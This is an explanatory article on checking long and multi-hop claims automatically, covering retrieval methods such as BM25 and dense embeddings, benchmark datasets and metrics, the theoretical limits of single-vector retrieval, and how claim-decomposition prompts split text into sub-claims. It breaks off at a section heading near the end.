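# Claim Decomposition and Iterative Retrieval for Checking Long and Multi-Hop Claims

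## What multi-hop claims are and how automated checking works

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement, called a *claim*, is true by comparing it with written evidence. The evidence usually comes from a large body of text such as Wikipedia, news sites or scientific abstracts. Software does worse on long claims and on *multi-hop claims*, which require facts from two or more documents to check. A common remedy combines *claim decomposition*, which splits the claim into smaller statements or questions, with *iterative retrieval*, which searches in rounds and uses earlier results to write each new query. Both techniques extend a simpler pipeline that researchers still use for comparison.

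### The basic pipeline

In the basic pipeline, a *retriever* uses the claim to search a document collection and returns the *k* highest-ranked passages, where *k* is often 5, 10 or 20. A *verifier* model then gives a verdict on whether those passages support the claim. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, call this two-stage design dominant and trace it to the 2018 competition around the FEVER dataset. The original FEVER system, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *FEVER*, had an extra step between retrieval and verification. After fetching the closest Wikipedia pages, it picked out the sentences most similar to the claim and passed only those to the verifier.

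Checking a claim is similar to answering a question, but Thorne and colleagues consider it harder because a false claim may not contain the information needed to refute it, whereas a question normally contains the information needed to find its answer. In their example, a sentence describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, although the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

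Newer pipelines often split the claim before checking it. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model breaks the claim into sub-claims, gathers evidence, and then writes a justification and a verdict.

A claim used by Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, shows why the extra step might help: "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in Canada". Two facts are enough to show that it is false:

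1. The director of *Interstellar* is Christopher Nolan.
2. Christopher Nolan was born in London.

Cameron was born in Canada, so a checker who looks him up first confirms that part of the claim but still cannot reach a verdict. Supporting the claim requires evidence for every part of it, while evidence against any one part is enough to refute it.

### How a retriever ranks documents

The older kind of retriever matches words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994) explain in *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*. BM25 gives a document a score for each query word that occurs in it and adds up the scores:

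$$\text{score} = \log\frac{N}{n} \times \frac{TF \times (K_1 + 1)}{K_1 \times (1 - b + b \times L) + TF}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n$ is the number that contain the word, $TF$ is the number of times the word occurs in this document, and $L$ is the document's length divided by the average length. $K_1$ and $b$ are tuning constants. Robertson and Spärck Jones found $K_1 = 2$ and $b = 0.75$ effective.

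The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 5.2 million articles, a word that occurs in 520 of them has a base weight of 4 (using logarithms to base 10), while a word that occurs in 520,000 has a weight of 1. The fraction adjusts this weight for repetition and document length. With the constants above, one occurrence in a document of average length gives a score equal to the base weight. Two occurrences give 1.5 times the base weight and ten give 2.5 times, and the score never exceeds three times the base weight, however often the word is repeated. One occurrence in a document twice the average length gives two-thirds of the base weight.

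For the *Interstellar* claim, BM25 gives higher scores to documents that contain "Interstellar", "Cameron" or "Canada". "Nolan" and "London" add nothing to a document's score because neither word is in the claim.

Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, can match texts that express the same idea in different words. For example, it can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage about its "villain". In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used one neural network to turn each passage into a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, and a second network to do the same for the query. A passage's score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The system computes the passage embeddings in advance, so each search only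 has to encode the query and find the highest-scoring of 21 million passages. The researchers trained the networks on pairs of questions and answering passages until each question scored higher with its own passage than with others, including some that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer.

Neither method is better on every dataset. In question answering, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of real Google queries, against 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, another set of questions, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. The annotators who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them, so their questions reuse its words. Claims that annotators write from a Wikipedia page may well share this bias towards word matching.

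In fact-checking, Usmanova and colleagues found that the better retrieval method depended on the dataset. On biomedical claims, an embedding-based system retrieved 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, while simple word matching retrieved 22%. On claims checked against the open web, word matching led at five results (12.6% to 7.7% for the better embedding-based system) but trailed at twenty.

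### Long claims and chained claims

Some long claims are just several claims joined together. One example in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of the film *Red Sundown*, based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three other names. Checking it takes two Wikipedia articles, one on the film and one on Patten. Both article titles appear in the claim, so the two searches can run in either order or at the same time.

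Other claims form a chain, in which a checker must resolve one part before searching for the next. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) deliberately created such claims for *HoVer*. One starting claim was that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006. Crowd-workers replaced "Patrick Carpentier" with a description, the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, so a checker needs a third article to identify him. They later replaced "Ford Fusion" with the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives, so the checker needs a fourth article.

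Each document needed to check a claim is a *hop*, so this claim went from two hops to four. Carpentier and the Ford Fusion became *bridge entities*, which are people, places or things that the claim does not name but that a checker must find before writing the next search. The number of hops does not determine whether the searches must follow a particular order. The *Red Sundown* claim has two hops but no bridge entity, so its searches can be done in either order. The *Interstellar* claim combines independent and chained searches. Its half about Cameron can be checked separately, while its other half is a chain with Nolan as the bridge.

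### Four datasets

Much of the evidence on decomposition comes from four datasets. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced the newest in *WiCE*. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Dataset | Size | Source of claims | Labels | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, by Thorne and colleagues | 185,445 claims | Annotators rewrote and altered sentences from Wikipedia introductions | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Finding the right sentences; but more than 87% of claims need only one article |
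| HoVer, by Jiang and colleagues | 26,171 claims | Crowd-workers rewrote question-answer pairs and swapped names for descriptions | Supported, not supported | Two to four articles per claim, with bridge entities |
| FEVEROUS, by Aly and colleagues | 87,026 claims | Annotators wrote claims from highlighted Wikipedia sentences or tables | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Long claims (25.3 tokens on average, against 9.4 in FEVER); evidence in text, table cells or both |
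| WiCE, by Kamoi and colleagues | 1,967 claims, split into 5,377 sub-claims | Real Wikipedia sentences | Supported, partially supported, not supported | Cited articles of about 120 sentences; support for only part of a claim |

Unlike the other datasets, WiCE involves no open search. The system checks each Wikipedia sentence against the web articles cited for it and must find the relevant passages in them. Pan and colleagues made FEVEROUS-S, a subset of FEVEROUS with 2,962 claims that need only text evidence, not table cells.

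Labels mean slightly different things in different datasets. If a sentence describes Shakira as Colombian, FEVER's guidelines favour labelling the claim that she is Canadian "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. FEVEROUS annotators asked themselves whether the claim would mislead them, and so marked it "refuted". HoVer combines these two labels into "not supported". When Jiang and colleagues had a sample of 100 HoVer claims labelled again, the new label matched the original for only 63% with three labels, but for 90% with the two combined. The *Interstellar* claim would be refuted in FEVER and FEVEROUS, not supported in HoVer, and partially supported in WiCE, because its half about Cameron is true. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare directly.

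All four also rely on Wikipedia. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) note in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that most datasets in the field do, and that language models handle simple Wikipedia claims better than real-world ones. ClaimDecomp, built from claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, is an exception. HoVer nevertheless remains in regular use. *ReflectFact* (2026), for example, reports its HoVer results by number of hops.

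### The measures

*Recall@k* measures the retriever by the share of the *gold evidence* that appears among its first *k* results. Gold evidence is the set of passages that annotators or the dataset's makers marked as sufficient for the verdict. Suppose the gold evidence for the *Interstellar* claim is one passage on the film and one on Nolan. If the top ten results include only the first, recall@10 is 1/2. The verifier cannot refute the claim from those results, so some researchers also report how often a search finds all the gold documents, which this one does not.

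Measures of verdict quality need to account for uneven classes, because accuracy alone can hide differences between verifiers. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported and 20 are refuted. A verifier that answers "supported" every time, without checking anything, is 80% accurate. Another that correctly labels 72 of the supported claims and 10 of the refuted ones is only slightly more accurate, at 82%.

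*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of correct answers within each class. The constant verifier gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and the other gets (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%.

*Macro-F1* also penalises false alarms. It is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is twice the number of correct answers for that class, divided by the sum of the number of claims given that label and the number that truly have it. The second verifier labelled 82 claims "supported", so its F1 for that class is 144 / (82 + 80) = 0.89. Its F1 for "refuted" is 20 / (18 + 20) = 0.53, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.71. The constant verifier scores 0.89 on "supported" and 0 on "refuted", for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

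FEVER, HoVer and FEVEROUS add a stricter score, which credits a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also found the right evidence. If a system judges ten supported or refuted claims, gets six verdicts right and finds the full evidence for three of those six, its accuracy is 60% and its strict score is 30%. Thorne and colleagues' original FEVER system had an accuracy of 50.91% and a strict score of 31.87%.

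### Three test conditions

Researchers test verifiers under up to three conditions, which differ in the evidence available:

- **Gold evidence:** the experimenter supplies the gold passages, and no search takes place.
- **Open search** (or "open-book"): the system must find its own evidence in a large collection.
- **No evidence** (or "closed-book" or "claim-only"): the verifier gets the claim and nothing else.

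On HoVer, a verifier that Jiang and colleagues built on the language model BERT reached 63.7% accuracy with no evidence, 73.7% with retrieved evidence and 81.2% with gold evidence. Search errors thus lowered accuracy by about 7.5 points. Even with no evidence, the verifier scored above the 50% that guessing would give, since half the claims in that test set are supported.

A verifier can beat guessing without evidence by using clues in the claim's wording or, if it is a large language model, by recalling facts from training data such as Wikipedia. Aly and colleagues report that a claim-only model scores about 62% on FEVER, where always giving the most common label scores 33%. On their own dataset, which they built to reduce such clues, a similar model scored 58%, against 56% for the most common label. To test memory, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented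 Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models only the claim. The models got 53% to 64% right on HoVer and 72% to 83% on a set of climate claims. A high score under open search may therefore depend less on the search than it seems.

Gold evidence does not guarantee a correct verdict. In the same experiments it raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS but by only 1 to 10 on HoVer. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked the language model FLAN-T5 for a verdict in a single step. Its macro-F1 on two-hop claims was 48.3 with no evidence, 69.0 with open search and 73.7 with gold evidence. On four-hop claims the scores were 51.1, 55.4 and 58.1, so giving the model every document it needed raised its score by only 7 points. Better search can solve only part of the problem for such claims, because the verifier also fails to combine the facts.

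Search errors remain the larger source of lost accuracy in other settings. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence improved accuracy by 14 to 22 points. They also found that adding passages retrieved by BM25 lowered the accuracy of large language models on a set of social-media claims about climate. Retrieval can also hurt newer models, as *MOF-VERIFY* (2026) shows in tests of hypotheses about metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. Averaged over three tasks, macro-F1 rose from 31.0 with no evidence to 54.7 with retrieved evidence and 67.3 with gold evidence. But on one of those tasks, retrieved evidence lowered GPT-5.4's score from 58.1 to 43.2, while gold evidence raised it to 64.5.

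## Why one search is not enough for a long or chained claim

A single search can find a document only if the document resembles the claim, and some of the documents a checker needs may not. Suppose BM25 searches four passages with the claim "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born ...":

| Passage | Main words it shares with the claim |
|---|---|
| James Cameron, a film director, was born in Ontario, Canada. | James, Cameron, film, director, born, Canada |
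| Denis Villeneuve, a film director, was born in Quebec, Canada. | film, director, born, Canada |
| *Interstellar* is a film by Christopher Nolan. | Interstellar, film |
| Christopher Nolan was born in London. | born |

The last passage refutes the claim, but the only word they share is "born". Most biographies contain that word, so it carries little weight, and the passage scores about the same as anyone else's biography. Villeneuve's passage scores higher, even though he has nothing to do with the claim.

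### The missing bridge entity

The search misses Nolan's birthplace because Nolan is a bridge entity, meaning that the checker learns his name only from the passage on the film. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the same dependency in question answering, where a system that searches only once does so before it has reached a conclusion that a later search may need.

*MRR-FV*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which a single search leads to the wrong verdict. The search returned two passages that resembled the claim, but neither covered the actor Mickey Rourke, so the verdict was "not enough information". A second search added the name "Iron Man" from the first results and found the missing passage, which led to the correct verdict, "supported".

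Embedding retrieval can sometimes avoid this problem. A model trained on many texts about *Interstellar* may place the phrase "the director of Interstellar" close to passages about Nolan. This is probably less reliable for obscure facts, such as who was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season.

### Several topics in one query

Finding evidence for a long claim is hard even when the claim names every subject. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that an embedding has the same size however long the text is. A claim about two subjects therefore gets an embedding somewhere between those of the two subjects.

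A simple model from S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, shows the effect. Each topic has its own embedding, almost at right angles to all the others, and the embedding of a text is the sum of its topics' embeddings, rescaled to length 1. The score of a document is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{topics shared by query and document}}{\sqrt{\text{topics in query} \times \text{topics in document}}}$$

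A passage about *Interstellar* alone scores 1 on a query about *Interstellar* alone. Its score falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, if the query also covers Cameron, and to 0.5 if the query covers four topics. A passage that mentions Cameron, *Interstellar* and one other topic scores 2/√6, or 0.82, on the two-topic query, so it outranks the passage about the film alone even if it doesn't name the film's director.

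A drop in a relevant passage's score matters more in a large collection, where some irrelevant passages score well by chance. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose irrelevant passages have an average score of zero, and the passage on the film scores six standard deviations above that. Among 21 million passages, an irrelevant one would outscore it in about one search in 50. If blending cuts its score to 71% of that, it would be only 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and about 230 irrelevant passages would outscore it.

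The researchers call this effect "drowning in documents". When they added a million web passages to SciFact, a set of scientific claims with their evidence, recall@10 for embedding retrieval fell by about 20%.

### One part of the claim filling the results

Retrievers normally score each document separately, so a passage's score doesn't increase when it covers a part of the claim that the other results miss. Suppose "Interstellar" has a BM25 weight of 4, "Cameron" 3, "James" 2 and "film" 1. The passage on *Interstellar* scores 5, while a passage on any film by James Cameron scores 6. If the collection has at least *k* passages on Cameron's films, they can fill all *k* results. The search then misses the passage that names Nolan, and the checker lacks the information it needs to write a second query.

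Returning more results helps, but the verifier then has more irrelevant text to read.

### A verdict based on part of the claim

A verifier that gives a single verdict on a long claim may accept it because most of it is true. Many claims in HoVer could cause this error. Jiang and colleagues created false claims by having workers or software change a detail in a true one, for example by replacing one word or swapping one name for another of the same type. Three-hop claims average 24 tokens, so changing one word leaves nearly all of the claim consistent with the evidence.

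In their results, the full system's accuracy was 73.7% but its strict score was only 14.5%, so it reached the correct verdict without the full evidence on about 59% of claims. People doing the same task had 88% accuracy and a strict score of 81%. The figures do not show how many of the system's errors came from accepting a mostly true claim.

Contradicting one phrase does not always refute a claim. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples says that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence that one film from that year had an English director contradicts the word "American", but Bale could have starred in another film that year. The verifier has to check each part of the claim and work out how the parts relate.

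### How losses grow with the number of hops

Even a good search is likely to miss something when a claim needs several documents. If a search finds each document with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all four of the documents a claim needs with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance is 64% for two documents and 51% for three. Average recall is 80% in every case, so it doesn't show how often at least one document is missing. To find all four documents 80% of the time, the search would have to find each one about 95% of the time.

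The original HoVer experiments from 2020 show a much steeper fall. Jiang and colleagues first searched Wikipedia with TF-IDF, a word-matching method that, like BM25, gives rare words more weight. A BERT model then picked documents from the top 20. The table gives percentages of claims, with the two TF-IDF rows covering only supported claims and the human results coming from a sample of 100 claims.

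| Measure | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed documents in the TF-IDF top 5 | 42.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| All needed documents in the TF-IDF top 100 | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| Exactly the right documents chosen by BERT | 34.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Exactly the right documents chosen by people | 85.0 | 82.4 | 65.8 |
| Correct verdict from BERT, gold evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
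| Correct verdict from BERT, no evidence | 57.5 | 67.7 | 63.6 |

If the search were equally likely to find each document, independently of the others, the 80.0% for two-hop claims would mean that it found each one about 89% of the time. The figure would then be about 72% for three-hop claims and 64% for four-hop claims. The actual figures were 39.2% and 15.6%, so the extra hops made the search harder in some way beyond adding more documents to find.

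Much of the difference comes from how the researchers lengthened the claims. Each extension added a document and usually removed an existing document's title from the claim, as with Patrick Carpentier and the Ford Fusion. The checker still needs the articles that the claim no longer names.

Verdict accuracy did not decline in the same way. With gold evidence, it was higher on three-hop claims than on two-hop claims, and only slightly lower on four-hop claims. For this verifier, which the researchers had trained on HoVer, more hops mainly made the search harder. In tests by Pan and colleagues, however, FLAN-T5 did much worse on four-hop claims even with gold evidence, and their reasoning programs helped more as the number of hops rose.

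### The limit on single-vector retrieval

Most embedding retrievers represent each text as a single vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that with vectors of a fixed size, only some combinations of documents can be returned together as the top results, whatever the query.

Their argument concerns a collection of *n* documents in which any *k* of them might be the right answer to some query. Each combination needs its own query vector, which must score those *k* documents above all the others by a clear gap. Take two combinations, A and B, and pick one document that belongs only to A and one that belongs only to B. The query for A must score the first document clearly above the second, and the query for B must do the reverse. Two nearly identical query vectors cannot give clearly opposite rankings, so the two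 vectors must lie a certain distance apart. All the vectors have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, which has room for only so many points at that distance from one another. This gives a limit:

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. On the right, *d* is how many numbers each vector contains, and 2γ is the required gap between scores. With a gap of 0.2, which the researchers consider typical, vectors need at least 521 numbers to be able to return any set of 100 documents from 10 million.

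The bound is much lower for a multi-hop claim. The formula gives a minimum of 25 numbers per vector for retrieving any four of the 5.4 million Wikipedia articles in FEVER's collection, and the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built uses 768. So the bound alone cannot explain why single-vector retrieval struggles with such claims.

Real vectors may need to be much longer than the minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, until a search could return any pair of documents together. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per vector, while the formula requires only 4. Extrapolating from such small collections, they estimated that 768 numbers per vector would be enough for all pairs of about 1.7 million documents.

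The LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 short profiles that list things a person likes. Its 1,000 queries all take the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct answers. Only 46 profiles are correct answers to any query, but the queries cover nearly all the possible pairs of them. The best single-vector models struggled to reach even 20% recall@100, while BM25 was close to perfect. BM25's advantage depended on exact word matches. In a version with only the 46 profiles, replacing the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of one embedding model, Qwen3, by 38.9%.

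### Is vector size really the problem?

Several researchers have replied that vector size does not explain these failures. In *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that vectors of about 2*k* numbers are enough to retrieve the top *k* documents from a collection of any size, if the gaps between scores can be arbitrarily small. S and colleagues reached a similar result of 2*k* + 1, or 5 numbers for LIMIT.

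The construction numbers the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any *k* of them, some polynomial of degree at most 2*k* is positive at those numbers and negative at all the others, because it can cross zero just before and just after each chosen number. The query vector holds the polynomial's coefficients, and the vector for document *x* holds the powers 1, *x*, *x*² and so on. Their dot product is the polynomial's value at *x*, so the *k* chosen documents score above zero and all the others score below.

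This works on paper, but the gaps may be far too small to use. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analysed a construction of this size. For pairs from 50,000 documents, their formula guarantees a gap of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below what the number formats in ordinary retrieval systems can distinguish. They also found that the vector size needed for the widest possible gap grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*) when retrieving *k* of *n* documents. When *k* is four, moving from a million documents to a billion multiplies the required size by only about 1.6. This helps explain why retrievers with fairly small vectors work on very large collections.

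The widest possible gap also shrinks as *k* grows. The final version of Wang and colleagues' paper shows that it approaches 1/√*k* in a large collection. That is 0.5 for four documents but only 0.1 for 100, so for 100 documents no vector size could provide the gap of 0.2 that the figure of 521 assumes. Bangachev and colleagues also found working vectors at much smaller sizes than Weller and colleagues did, by using a different training objective. The estimate of 1.7 million documents may therefore be too pessimistic.

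Weller and colleagues fitted the 46 profiles into vectors of 12 numbers, but real models with far larger vectors failed on them. Researchers still disagree about whether more training would fix those models. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples, recall@10 rose from almost nothing to only 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a different model on part of LIMIT itself, and recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%.

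Some of that larger gain may come from the dataset's design. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, so a model that learned only which profiles those are, and ranked them at random, would reach 22%. The training also lowered the model's recall@100 on ordinary web search from 63% to 38%.

### What better embeddings and longer context windows repair

Measurements in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the weak point is turning the query into the right vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues used 20 search datasets, which consist mostly of questions and search requests, and kept the document vectors fixed. For each query, they calculated a vector that would return as many of the right documents as possible. These ideal vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly every dataset. Vectors from trained models rarely reached 50% and were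 often below 25%, and even returning 100 documents did not close the gap.

Training on more examples did not fix this. On BRIGHT, a set of complex questions that often share few words with the relevant documents, the larger model reached 98% recall on the questions it was trained on but only 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues note that a better training method might help.

Multi-vector retrievers are more promising for claims that cover several topics. They keep a separate vector for each token, such as "Cameron" and "Interstellar", match each query token with the closest document token, and add up the scores. In experiments by S and colleagues, training raised a multi-vector model's recall@10 on LIMIT from 40% to 98%, with almost no loss on web search.

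Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some search tasks, a single vector must be exponentially larger than a set of vectors that does the same job. On ANDOR, the benchmark they built from such tasks, single-vector models did poorly and barely improved with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. But using several vectors does not add Nolan's name to the query, so a multi-vector retriever will still miss him unless it learned his link to the film in training.

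Longer context windows let a verifier read more passages, so one part of the claim is less likely to crowd out the others. When the whole collection fits in the window, the retriever's limits no longer matter. Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best embedding model had a recall@2 below 60% on the same task.

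Wikipedia is too large to fit in a model's context window. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, and if each had 100 words, a window of a million words would hold only one in 2,100 of them. A retriever must still choose which passages to include, and in the 2020 HoVer experiments even the top 100 documents lacked at least one needed article for 84% of four-hop claims.

Mishra and colleagues add that language models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input. Gemini's perfect score suggests this is less of a problem for newer models, at least with 46 short documents.

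## Splitting a claim into sub-claims

Claim decomposition lets a system search for each part of a claim separately. The *Interstellar* claim, for example, splits into two *sub-claims*, which are smaller statements that the system checks one at a time:

1. James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. The director of *Interstellar* was born in Canada.

Passages about Cameron no longer crowd out the passage on the film, though finding Nolan's birthplace still takes a further search.

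The *decomposer* is the model or prompt that splits the text. Most current decomposers are prompts for a large language model, containing an instruction, a few worked examples and the text to split. The instruction can be a single line, as in FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 for scoring the accuracy of generated biographies, where the instruction is to break a sentence down into independent facts. Other researchers have since added steps, mainly to check long answers written by chatbots. A single claim needs less preparation, but splitting it raises many of the same problems.

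### The steps

A full decomposer selects the statements that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites them to make sense on their own, splits them into sub-claims, and drops any sub-claim that the original text does not support. Few systems do all four steps. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which makes a separate language model call for each of the first three steps. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a method that does all three in one prompt.

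The selection step removes opinions, advice and speculation. For example, one chatbot sentence said that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify kept the number and dropped "mind blowing". People do not always agree on which sentences are checkable. When three annotators sorted chatbot sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson, their agreement was only 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.72 after discussion and more practice.

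*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a statement so that it stands alone. For instance, the model replaces "it" with "Canada", or "next year" with a date. The model needs the surrounding text to do this, so VeriScore's prompt includes up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after. Claimify also looks for sentences with two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. If the context doesn't show which reading is correct, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

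Splitting can lose the links between facts. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, give the example of a chatbot stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and "as such" has no king. A decomposer could split this into the sub-claims that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and that it has no king. Both were true while Elizabeth II reigned, but neither contains the faulty reasoning in "as such". To prevent such losses, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have the model list the relations that the sub-claims must preserve, such as cause, time order and attribution, before it splits the claim.

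In the last step, a language model checks each sub-claim against the original sentence alone, and the system drops those that the sentence does not support. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend this filter in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) so that a checker doesn't count something the decomposer added as an error in the original text. The filter cannot restore facts that the decomposer left out.

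### The same text split in different ways

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, show how two prompts split one passage about a Russian fighter aircraft, the Sukhoi Su-57:

| Part of the passage | FActScore's prompt | VeriScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in development | The Su-57 has faced challenges; they include delays; they include budget constraints | The Su-57 has faced challenges; it has had delays; it has had budget constraints |
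| Concerns | There are concerns about "the aircraft's engine"; and about "the aircraft's stealth capabilities" | The same two concerns, each naming the Su-57 |
| What its success will depend on | A variety of factors; "one factor" is performance in combat; "another factor" is meeting the needs of the Russian military | Nothing |

FActScore's prompt covers the whole passage, but some of its sub-claims are useless as search queries. A search for concerns about "the aircraft's engine" could return a page about any aircraft, and "one factor" leaves out what it is a factor in. VeriScore's sub-claims all name the Su-57, but they omit the last sentence of the passage.

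The two prompts have different purposes. Min and colleagues wanted single facts, so that a score could show exactly which details were wrong. Song and colleagues wanted only checkable statements, each describing one event or state with any details of time, place or identity it needs. Hu and colleagues count the missing sentence as an omission of key information, but leaving out a vague forecast may be correct by VeriScore's own standard. Claimify would probably drop the forecast too, because it treats speculation about the future as uncheckable.

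Claim-Split, which Kamoi and colleagues developed for WiCE, also produces individual facts but does not split them as finely. According to Wanner and colleagues, its annotation guidelines included a sub-claim that could be divided further and told annotators to ignore this. They compared several decomposers on a sentence saying that the mathematician John Nash showed a natural talent for mathematics when young and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 1948 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Claim-Split produced four sub-claims, FActScore's prompt produced nine, and the researchers wrote twelve by hand.

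These differences affect how much a single error costs. Suppose Nash's degrees had been in chemistry and everything else in the sentence were true:

| Split | Sub-claims | Made false by the error | Share still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-Split | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 6 | 33% |
| By hand | 12 | 2 | 83% |

FActScore's prompt does worst here because its sub-claims repeat each other. The first is that Nash earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, and the second is that he earned both degrees in mathematics. Later ones add the institute and then the year. Each sub-claim that repeats "mathematics" fails again, so more sub-claims do not always locate an error more precisely.

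### Four qualities that conflict

Researchers use different names for the qualities of a good split, but most of them measure some of these four:

- *Atomicity* is how far each sub-claim has been reduced to a single fact.
- *Coverage* is how much of the checkable information in the original appears in the sub-claims.
- *Faithfulness*, also called entailment or coherence, means that every sub-claim follows from the original.
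- *Standing alone* means that a reader can understand each sub-claim without the original text.

Faithful sub-claims preserve the meaning of the original claim, even when it is false. Wanner and colleagues use a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A faithful decomposer must return "Charles Babbage was French", although he was English. If it corrects or drops the mistake, the error never reaches the verifier.

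A sub-claim is hard to make both atomic and clear on its own, because the details that make it clear are also extra facts. Wanner and colleagues wrote worked examples, aiming for the smallest possible units. In one, the sub-claims of "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" include "Miller has been described as an architect". Metropolitansky and Larson warn against almost the same sub-claim, because a page about a building architect named John Miller would appear to support it.

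Atomicity also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags. A decomposer could split it into one statement for each state, then continue to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They do not score atomicity for this reason, and because earlier work found that it had no consistent benefit for fact-checking.

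Covering everything in a text conflicts with leaving out what evidence can't settle. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE, and DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. SAFE uses an extended version of FActScore's prompt and then rewrites each sub-claim in a separate step, while DnD splits and rewrites in a single prompt. They had GPT-4o break the answers' sentences into pieces of information, mark each piece as checkable or not, and look for it in the sub-claims.

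| Method | Sub-claims faithful to the source | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore is the strictest and misses nearly half of the checkable information. DnD covers the most but also keeps four-fifths of the opinions and speculation. Claimify has the best balance, although its developers ran the test themselves, on a single dataset, and used GPT-4o for both splitting and judging. They reviewed samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

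Song and colleagues had earlier asked three people to compare sub-claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgements. They complained that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping sub-claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". But they were choosing the list with the least uncheckable content, the criterion on which VeriScore is strongest. Given the results in the table, a question about missing facts might have produced a closer result.

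### How much context to add back

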